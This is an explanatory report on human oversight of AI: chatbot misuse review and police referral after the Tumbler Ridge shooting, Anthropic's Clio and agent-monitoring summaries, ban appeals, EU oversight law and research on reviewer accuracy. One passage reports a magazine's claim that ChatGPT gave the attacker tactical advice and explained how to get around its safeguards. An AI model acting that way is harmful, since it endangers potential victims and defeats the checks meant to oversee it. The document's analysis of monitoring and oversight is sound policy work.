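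Anthropic also reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. It sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which leaves little to judge because it detects known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Mistakes are more likely there, so human review would be more useful, but Anthropic does not specify on its transparency page whether anyone does it.

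### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the victims were pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

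O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company put the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

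The review does not seem to have been careless. UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the conversations pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to warn the authorities, but the leaders declined. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral. O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement among staff.

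Staff had therefore reviewed the case, so a rule requiring human review would have changed nothing. Automation bias doesn't explain the outcome, since the software had raised an alert and, on the newspaper's account, some of the staff wanted to go further. The dispute is about the threshold for referral. A user who names a school and a date meets both parts of OpenAI's test, but someone who has spent weeks asking about attacks without choosing a place or a day may be just as dangerous and is hard to describe as an imminent risk.

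The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the authorities released her name. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed it.

CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) summarises a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave the attacker tactical advice and, on the second account, explained how to get around its safeguards. The magazine does not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to questions about the article. If the report is accurate, the automatic blocking of replies also failed.

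British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, alleging negligence and a defective product. According to the complaint, quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The RCMP is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force. No court has ruled on these allegations. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that one report would certainly have stopped the attack. Much would have depended on what the police could do in June 2025 with conversations that named no date.

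### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help staff assess difficult cases.

She dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, which probably puts it before the shooting. She did not mention reviewing again the accounts that OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. If the company had reopened the cases that came closest to the old threshold, it might have referred this one in time. A company could reasonably do this whenever it lowers a threshold, since few cases are likely to have prompted serious debate.

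OpenAI also promised direct contacts for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April 2026 its trigger for telling the police was still "an imminent and credible risk", so the change is in how staff interpret those words. OpenAI had written in August 2025 that it "may" refer such cases to the police, but in April 2026 it wrote that it does notify them.

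Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### Who should set the threshold

Official inquiries into the case were still open in the autumn of 2026. The RCMP was investigating in late September, and its spokesman said that every company asked for information had complied. According to The Canadian Press, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and the attacker's exchanges with its applications, but the company did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June, and in September it ordered OpenAI to produce the information. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

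The commissioner is examining how OpenAI used personal information and whether the chatbot's replies could influence behaviour, so even a completed investigation might not settle whether the company should have called the police. Canadian privacy regulators published findings on OpenAI in May 2026, but these concerned a 2023 complaint about consent and training data.

A bill before the Canadian Parliament deals with the threshold more directly. Clause 17 of Bill C-34, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill was still in Parliament on 19 October, when the justice minister tabled an analysis of its effects on constitutional rights,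 Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

This test is looser than OpenAI's because the harm need not be imminent. The account banned in June 2025 might have met the looser test, although outsiders cannot be sure without reading the conversations. Clause 17 provides for guidelines on what companies "should" do and does not itself oblige them to call the police. The clause also does not mention human review, so a company could apparently let software send the reports.

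Under clause 12, nothing in the bill requires a service to search proactively for harmful content, though regulations could require technical measures against child sexual abuse material. The bill could therefore lower the threshold for reporting the cases a company finds but still allow the company to search less and so have fewer cases to report.

### The privacy case against human readers

Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that staff read some conversations and might call the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague or a doctor. Someone who is troubled by violent thoughts but does not intend to act on them may stop asking for help if a stranger could read the request. OpenAI accepted part of this argument. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature"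 of ChatGPT conversations.

Unannounced police visits cause distress, which OpenAI gave as a reason for not referring more cases. Many innocent people could be involved because real attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users, 30 of whom discuss an attack they are planning. A good classifier flags 27 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 30,000 people. Reviewers would then read the conversations of more than 1,100 innocent people for each person planning an attack.

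If the reviewers referred 20 of the planners and 1% of the innocent users, police would visit 300 innocent people. With a lower threshold, they might refer 25 planners and 5% of the innocent users. Police would then learn of five more planners and 1,200 more innocent people. Some people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting. But police would also have to investigate 1,525 reports instead of 320, and might give each one less time.

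The same figures give a reason to have people read flagged conversations. Without reviewers, the company would have to ignore the 30,027 flags or let software act on them, and OpenAI warns that software may not fully capture intent or nuance. At the stricter threshold, the reviewers spare 29,700 innocent people a police visit. Privacy is therefore a stronger objection to reading conversations at random than to reading flagged ones.

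OpenAI limits its reviewers' access, makes them work in secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. This reduces the risk of a leak, but a stranger still reads the conversation, and the user may not have meaningfully agreed to it. Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings* summarises the Canadian findings of May 2026 that OpenAI lacked valid consent for some of its uses of personal information, including users' conversations. The findings concerned the development and operation of older models, so they don't settle whether misuse review needs consent.

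Confidentiality also makes a company's reporting threshold hard to check. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused officials' request to see the attacker's conversations. Bruno thinks a duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but he objects equally to a threshold that nobody outside the company can examine. Without exposing anyone's messages, OpenAI could publish how many accounts its staff reviewed, escalated and referred each year. Outsiders could then at least see whether a change in the criteria had any effect. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but did not commit to particular figures.

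### Reading summaries instead of conversations

Analysts can find some kinds of misuse without opening individual conversations. Anthropic introduced a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. Suppose 600 accounts each ask Claude to write one enthusiastic review of the same headphones. Clio would process them as follows:

1. Claude reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and the topic. Here the topic might be "writing a customer review of headphones".
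2. Software converts the topics into lists of numbers, which are close together when the meanings are similar, and uses them to group the conversations.
3. Claude writes a title and a short description for each group, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
4. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
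5. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings so that an analyst can browse them.

An analyst who sees a large group of conversations about headphone reviews may suspect a campaign of fake reviews. A classifier that judged each conversation separately would probably find nothing wrong, because asking for help with a single review is harmless.

The fourth step protects privacy by removing unusual cases, which include lone attackers. Conversations from one person planning a shooting would probably be removed at this point or end up in a large group about violent fiction. Claude may also misdescribe a conversation in the first step, and the analyst would not see the original text that could reveal the mistake. Clio is therefore much better suited to detecting coordinated abuse than a case like Tumbler Ridge.

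A summary is also weak evidence against any particular user. Some of the 600 accounts may belong to people who bought the headphones and liked them. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it said it did not use the results for automatic enforcement. Someone still has to review accounts individually to ban the right ones, so Clio reduces the amount people have to read but doesn't eliminate it.

In February 2025, Anthropic extended the use of summaries to monitoring Claude when it operates a computer. Its method, hierarchical summarisation, summarises each interaction and then summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can see a pattern across many steps and decide what to read in full. An agent that clicks on advertisements all day, for example, may be part of a fraud, even though a single click looks harmless. Unlike Clio's large groups, these summaries can point to a single account.

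### Appeals

A user who thinks a ban was wrong can appeal to either company. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", and its April statement gives no figures. Anthropic asks the user to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Its Safeguards Team can then investigate further, and the company promises to reply as soon as it can. Users whose personal accounts Anthropic banned under its usage policy can still log in to export or delete their data without winning an appeal.

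Anthropic published its appeal figures for late 2024 in *Platform Security* (2025) and its number of bans for late 2025 in the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals, reproduces the company's appeal figures for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
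| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans increased about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate as bans rose, its staff may have become more willing to reverse bans, or one faulty rule may have banned many legitimate users at once. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

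The appeal figures also give only a minimum for the number of wrongful bans. In each period, users appealed about 3.5% of bans. Applying the 10.6% success rate to all 11.4 million bans would be wrong, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Nobody is likely to appeal most of the bans on a network of several thousand fraudulent accounts, such as the one Claude found on New Year's Eve. But some people who did nothing wrong will have opened an account with another company instead of appealing. Anthropic could estimate the true rate of wrongful bans by having staff review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

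Reviewing appeals takes far less staff time than reviewing every ban in advance. At ten minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or 64 full-time employees for six months. Checking every ban would take about 900 employees over the same period. Waiting for an appeal is a small inconvenience for someone who uses Claude to plan holidays, but a serious problem for a business whose product depends on it.

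No AI Lockout argues that users often face only "a form and silence", and that public pressure can get a platform's attention when a private appeal does not. It calls for every appeal to receive a real review, a reason and a way to regain access. European Union law already prevents online platforms from leaving complaints entirely to software.

Companies can restore an account on appeal, but they need to check police referrals before sending them because a visit from armed officers cannot be undone. Appeals also don't reveal cases that monitoring missed, because users who were never flagged have nothing to appeal.

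## European Union laws that require a person

European Union law requires human involvement mainly when software makes a decision about someone, such as removing a trader's listing from an online marketplace. The requirements are looser for systems that monitor water pipes, and hardly any apply to systems that monitor a shop's website. The rules are in the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and similar services, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

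### The power to override

Suppose a water company uses an AI system to monitor the pressure in its mains. When the pressure drops suddenly, the system classifies the drop as a burst pipe and closes a valve to keep the street from flooding. This system is probably high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 would apply to it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it as its own) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The water company's operators must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, and to stop the system in a safe state. For the valves, a safe state might mean that each one stays where it is, because opening them all could send water into a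 broken pipe.

This list does not require an operator to approve each closure. The system may shut a valve on its own, and an operator may reopen it later. The power to "reverse" an output would have little purpose if an operator had to approve every output first. Article 14 mostly requires what the 2019 ethics guidelines call a human on the loop.

Article 14 could be read as requiring a person's approval before some actions. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, and it must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. If the valve supplies a hospital's dialysis unit, five minutes without water could harm patients before anybody reopened it. The provider might well have to require a person's approval before the system closes the valve. Article 14 contains no general approval rule, so this requirement would depend on the danger of closing that particular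 valve.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires human approval for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate.

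If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, both will wrongly confirm about one in a hundred, provided their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes may not be independent, since both are looking at the same blurred photograph. This rule applies to remote biometric identification, not product monitoring, but it shows how lawmakers worded a requirement for approval before action. They wrote that "no action or decision" may be taken without it, and they used no such wording in the rest of Article 14.

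### Which monitoring systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product. It may also be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

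For most product monitoring, the classification therefore depends on what counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for service efficiency, automation or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

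The critical infrastructure category has a further condition. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises draft guidelines on classification that the Commission published in May 2026. According to this summary, the organisation using the system must have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same pressure monitor would be outside the category at a small supplier without that status.

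Recital 55 of the Act gives the monitoring of water pressure and the control of fire alarms in cloud computing centres as examples of safety components. The first six rows of the table come from the draft guidelines, which add more examples. The last row applies the same tests to the web shop whose software checks for failed payments.

| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water monitoring system | Yes | It directly protects the water supply |
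| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
| Anomaly detection for the stability or shutdown of an electricity grid | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |
| Handling trouble tickets or predicting network load | No | It improves the service |
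| Cybersecurity monitoring of an energy network | No | The guidelines separate cybersecurity from safety |
| Watching a web shop for failed payments | Almost certainly not | A failure costs sales, and the shop is not critical infrastructure |

The web shop could therefore let its software undo faulty releases all night with no duty under Article 14. The article probably also doesn't apply to agents that repair Google's services or those of cloud customers, when the agents only keep a service running. It would apply to a fire-alarm controller in the same data centre.

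The exemption for quality control may not cover a drug maker's vial classifier, because a cracked vial is a safety problem. But Annex I of the AI Act does not list the EU's medicines legislation, so the draft Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines would probably govern the classifier instead.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) count detecting a situation that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function. Yet they exclude patrol robots in heating plants if the robots only detect problems and cannot intervene. A system that detects a leak and alerts an operator, but cannot close a valve, seems to fit both descriptions. The final guidelines may not resolve this because they are not binding. The draft guidelines state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

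Adding a person to approve each result would probably not take a system out of the category, because whether it counts as a safety component depends on its purpose and on what happens if it fails. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that only do preparatory work, but according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines do not count a system as preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation.

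### Competent people at the company that uses the system

The water company is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night operator who has to wake her manager before reopening a valve lacks the authority to override the system, even if she understands it well.

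Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and sets no minimum number of overseers. If one operator watches 40 pumping stations and each raises three alerts an hour, she has 30 seconds for each alert, barely enough to open it. The company has formally assigned a competent person. A regulator could still argue that she lacks the necessary support, but Article 26 gives no workload figure for judging that.

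The company must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may be a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. During the suspension, the company needs another way to detect burst pipes, so one that dismissed all its control-room staff when it bought the system would have trouble complying.

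### Monitoring an AI product after sale

The AI Act also has a "post-market monitoring" rule, which requires providers of high-risk systems to track how well those systems perform after release but does not require people to review results. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and use them to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. According to the Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose is to let providers learn from use and take corrective action in time.

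Article 72 does not require a person to check each result, or even each log. If the pressure system's provider has 50 customers, it could have software compare the logs with repair records and alert an engineer only when the share of missed bursts rises. Until an alert goes off, the software would be monitoring the AI product without human supervision.

The provider has to keep evaluating compliance with Article 14, among other requirements, so the data should cover the operators as well as the software. For example, the provider could record how often operators reverse a closure and how long they take. If no operator at any of the 50 companies has reversed a closure in a year, either the system is very accurate or the operators aren't checking. The provider could find out which by counting how many of the closures that later proved wrong the operators had caught. The Commission has until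 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, and could use it to ask for these figures.

### Later deadlines and older systems

None of this binds the water company yet. The July amendment postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Union gave the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities as the reason. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service last updated on 21 October 2026, still has the Act taking full effect in 2028, so there is no sign of a further postponement.

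Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, but in practice it probably covers little until the classification rules apply.

Many systems will be exempt for longer, because the Act generally does not cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. According to the 2026 regulation, this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. If the pressure system first goes on sale in November 2027, a private water company could buy a copy in 2029 and have no duties under Article 14 or 26. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even with an older system.

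Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. A supplier that replaces its model every few months would struggle to argue that the design is unchanged, but one that only adjusts an alarm threshold might succeed.

The July amendment may also reduce what Article 14 covers. By August 2028, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation for AI in machinery, such as the system that stops an industrial press. For other products in Annex I, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing safety law gives equal protection, so that AI Act requirements, possibly including human oversight, can be limited.

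### A seller whose listing disappears

The DSA and the GDPR already apply, and they require a person at a different point in the process than the AI Act does. Suppose Inês runs a one-woman business in Porto selling phone chargers on a large online marketplace. The marketplace's AI compares her photographs with those of recalled products, classifies one charger as unsafe and removes the listing within seconds. The charger is actually a newer model in the same casing as a recalled one. The AI is almost certainly not high-risk under the AI Act, because a marketplace is neither a product covered by Annex I nor one of the uses in Annex III.

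The DSA allows the marketplace to carry out the removal without human involvement. The marketplace must give Inês its reasons, including whether it used automated means, and she has at least six months to complain free of charge. If she does, Article 20(6) requires the marketplace to decide her complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

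Software may therefore sort the complaints and perhaps draft the answers, but the decision can't rest on software alone. The article doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a complaint or what she must look at. For the charger, a qualified reviewer would at least need to know that the model number matters more than the casing.

This arrangement suits dangerous products. If the charger could catch fire, leaving it on sale until someone reviewed it would put buyers at risk. But if it is safe, Inês loses sales until the marketplace answers her.

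People who report a product can also use the complaint procedure. A customer whose charger overheated can complain if the marketplace refuses to remove the listing, which helps the company find some of the problems its system missed. People banned from a chatbot may not have this right, since it covers platforms that spread users' material to the public. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, are exempt unless the EU has designated their platform as very large.

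Article 22 of the GDPR concerns the removal itself. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Inês may be able to use this right as a sole trader, but a limited company could not, because the GDPR protects people.

Whether the effect is significant depends on her business. If the charger brings in €120 of the €3,000 she earns each month, losing the listing is an annoyance. If it brings in €2,700, she may be unable to pay her rent. The marketplace could also argue that its AI judged a charger, not a person. That argument would be much weaker if the software had closed her whole account because of her sales history.

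If Article 22 applies, the marketplace may leave the decision to software only if the decision is necessary for its contract with Inês, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if she has given explicit consent. Otherwise, a person has to be involved before the removal takes effect. When the marketplace relies on the contract or her consent, she has at least the right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision.

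| | DSA, Article 20(6) | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any user of the platform, including a company | Individual people only |
| Decision covered | The answer to a complaint | The removal, if software alone decides it and the effect is serious enough |
| When a person is needed | After a complaint | Before the removal, or afterwards on request under some exceptions |

The marketplace might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on each removal. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, notes that the GDPR requires "meaningful" human involvement. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By similar reasoning, an employee who confirms 200 removals an hour without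 looking at the products would probably not count as meaningful human involvement.

The GDPR rule may become looser. The Commission has proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect.

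### Testing whether the oversight works

Under all three laws, an inspector has to tell real oversight from the appearance of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses this problem for Article 14 and compares two kinds of test. It is a workshop position paper with no experiment of its own.

One is a checklist. An auditor at the water company might confirm that the operators have been told about automation bias, have had adequate training and have a stop button. These checks are cheap and easy to repeat, but the company can pass all three while an operator still accepts every closure the system makes.

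Article 14 requires the system's design to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but their awareness is easier to document than whether they resist the bias. It is also uncertain whether training would help. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, told Andrews that professional experience may not prepare people to evaluate AI results, and that there is little research on what would improve judges' use of AI advice.

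Some companies lack even a proper checklist. An article published by IAPP describes teams that cite an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for the pressure system, but not whether that person knows how the system fails or has time to watch it.

The alternative is to test the operators at work. Langer and colleagues suggest that overseers monitor a system for a set period while someone measures whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override them correctly. The water company could do this with simulated false closures, much as a drug maker might add defective vials to a shift's work. It could also try two screen designs and keep the one that helps operators catch more false closures.

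Such tests are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments. Small samples don't prove much. If the operators catch 18 of 20 false closures, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The result may not apply to another company, or to the same one after a software update or staff change, and there is no agreed rule on how often to repeat the test.

Some duties are harder still to measure because there is no agreed right answer. An engineer can usually establish afterwards whether a pipe burst, but fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether an overseer should have stepped in.

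Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. Small firms may instead hold back from using AI because they can't tell what the law requires. The researchers suggest combining the methods, for example by testing people when a checklist gives no clear result.

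That would still miss an operator who accepts every output, because her checklist gives a clear result. It would be better to choose where to test by the harm a wrong output could do and by warning signs such as a year without an override. The provider might already have the override figures from its monitoring under Article 72.

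## What human review adds and what it costs

Rules that require a human check are based on the assumption that the check improves the result. Before a company decides where to assign reviewers, it can estimate whether the check improves results for its own product and how much it costs.

### An invented example: 10,000 boilers

A hypothetical company has sold 10,000 internet-connected gas boilers. Each boiler reports daily on its temperature, pressure and burner, and on an average day 20 of them have a fault. An AI system flags 90% of the faulty boilers and 1% of the others. It therefore raises 18 true alerts and about 100 false alarms a day, and misses two faults.

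If the company acts on every alert at once, it takes about 100 needless actions a day. Having reviewers spend five minutes on each alert would take 9.8 hours a day. If they confirm 95% of the true alerts and wrongly approve 10% of the false alarms, needless actions fall from about 100 to 10 a day. However, the reviewers also reject an average of 0.9 true alerts a day, which raises missed faults from 2 to 2.9.

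Better reviewers could not bring the number of missed faults below two a day, because they see only alerts. To look for those two, the company could check a random 2% of the unflagged reports, which would add 198 reports and 16.5 hours of work a day. The sample would contain a missed fault about once every 25 days, so finding each one would take about 412 hours, even if the reviewers recognised every fault in the sample.

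| What people check | Hours a day | Needless actions a day | Missed faults a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | About 100 | 2 |
| Every alert | 9.8 | About 10 | 2.9 |
| Every alert and 2% of the other reports | 26.3 | About 10 | Just under 2.9 |

Checking all 10,000 reports would take 833 hours a day, which is full-time work for 104 people.

### When review pays

Checking alerts pays when the needless actions it prevents are worth more than the reviewers' labour, the delay to real repairs and the extra misses. The daily costs are:

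Without review: 100a + 2m

With review: 10a + 9.8w + 17d + 2.9m

Here *a* is the cost of a needless action, *m* the cost of a missed fault, *w* an hour's pay and *d* the cost of delaying one real repair. The 17 repairs are the true alerts that the reviewers confirm. The two faults that the AI missed cost the same either way, so they cancel out, and review pays if:

90a > 9.8w + 17d + 0.9m

Suppose the company responds to an alert by sending a technician. A needless visit costs €80, an hour of review costs €40, and a missed fault does €150 of damage before the customer notices it. Delay costs only €1 per repair, because the technician would not arrive until the next day anyway. The company could also respond by restarting the boiler remotely, which would leave the customer without heating for a few minutes, an inconvenience worth perhaps €1.

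| Per day | Technician's visit | Remote restart |
|---|---|---|
| Needless actions prevented | €7,200 | €90 |
| Labour | €392 | €392 |
| Delay to real repairs | €17 | €17 |
| Extra misses | €135 | €135 |
| Result of review | Saves €6,656 | Loses €454 |

The AI and the reviewers are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the cost of a needless action. Review breaks even when that cost is about €6. Reviewing restarts would lose money even if the reviewers were unpaid, because the delay and the extra misses cost more than the needless restarts.

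If a missed fault costs more than about €7,500, checking the alerts also does more harm than good, even for technicians' visits, because the reviewers reject nearly one true alert a day. Faults that can leak carbon monoxide might well cost that much. The company would then do better to send a technician to all 118 boilers.

Reviewing each alert for five minutes can also cause hours of delay. If all the alerts arrive at six in the morning and one person works through them, the average alert takes about five hours to clear. If they arrive around the clock, somebody has to be on duty for 24 hours to do 9.8 hours of work, and the labour cost rises to €960 a day. The company can accept the delay for visits. For an online service, the delay may matter more than anything else, which is why Google judges many of its tools by the time they take to mitigate an incident.

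The rule leaves out costs that are hard to price, such as the privacy of a chatbot user whose conversation a stranger reads.

### Rare faults and wandering attention

The reviewers' 95% is a guess, and it may be too high when real faults are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered grey images, an artificial version of checking luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

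Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, investigated the causes with simpler displays. In the harder of two tasks, people had to examine how each item's parts were arranged. In the easier one, a single feature made the target stand out, such as a horizontal line among vertical ones. People missed targets more often in both tasks when targets were rare, but apparently for different reasons. In the harder task they stopped searching too soon, while in the easier one they seem to have given the usual answer by mistake. A compulsory pause before answering removed the effect in the easier task but not in the harder one. In another experiment, every display contained a target and people had to report its orientation. Rarity increased errors when there were two possible answers, but not when there were four.

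The size of the effect varies between experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, citing Rich and colleagues among others, reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of displays or fewer.

Greying out the "Approve" button for ten seconds might therefore prevent slips, but it would do little for a reviewer who stops halfway through a long log. A form on which the reviewer enters which part has failed might work better than a yes-or-no choice, though a boiler's log is very different from a display of lines.

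Even experts miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* (2013), specialists missed 30% of cancers during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when half the cases were positive. The effect also appears when people watch a continuous stream, which is closer to live monitoring. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants looked for two features at once and missed the rarer one more often.

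At the boiler company, 15% of the alerts are real, close to the proportion at which Wolfe's participants missed 16%. If the reviewers also missed 16%, they would reject 2.9 true alerts a day instead of 0.9, and total misses would rise to 4.9. Review would still be worth its cost for technicians' visits. The unflagged reports are a much harder case because only about one in 5,000 contains a fault. If the 104 people who checked every report missed 30% of the faults, they would miss six a day, three times as many as the AI.

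These percentages may not carry over exactly, because an alert already points to one boiler and the reviewer does not have to search for it. Rarity still seems to matter, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva in which participants picked the item that most resembled the target, then decided whether it was the target. The effect of rarity returned in this second decision, which is much like the one an alert reviewer makes.

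Whether reviewers learn the outcome may also matter. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that 106 people who received feedback missed more targets when these were rare, while 98 people without feedback raised more false alarms instead. A reviewer who never hears what the technician found might start to see faults in normal readings. The evidence is inconsistent, though, because people without feedback in one of Becker's experiments missed nearly a third of the targets and raised few false alarms.

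In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If reviewers' misses have the same cause, shorter shifts might help. Langer and colleagues mention a maximum duration for oversight tasks as something an auditor could check.

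### When a person makes the AI's result worse

A person and an AI together do not always do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper expresses the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

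Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its answer and a person made the final decision, as in most alert review.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its score by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same screen layout and pool of participants for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

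| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Accepting every AI answer about the hotel reviews would have given a score of 73%. The participants did worse because they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With the birds, they were better at judging when to trust it. People can therefore make mistakes by ignoring good advice as well as through automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues cite both to explain the losses, but their pooled figures do not show how much each contributes.

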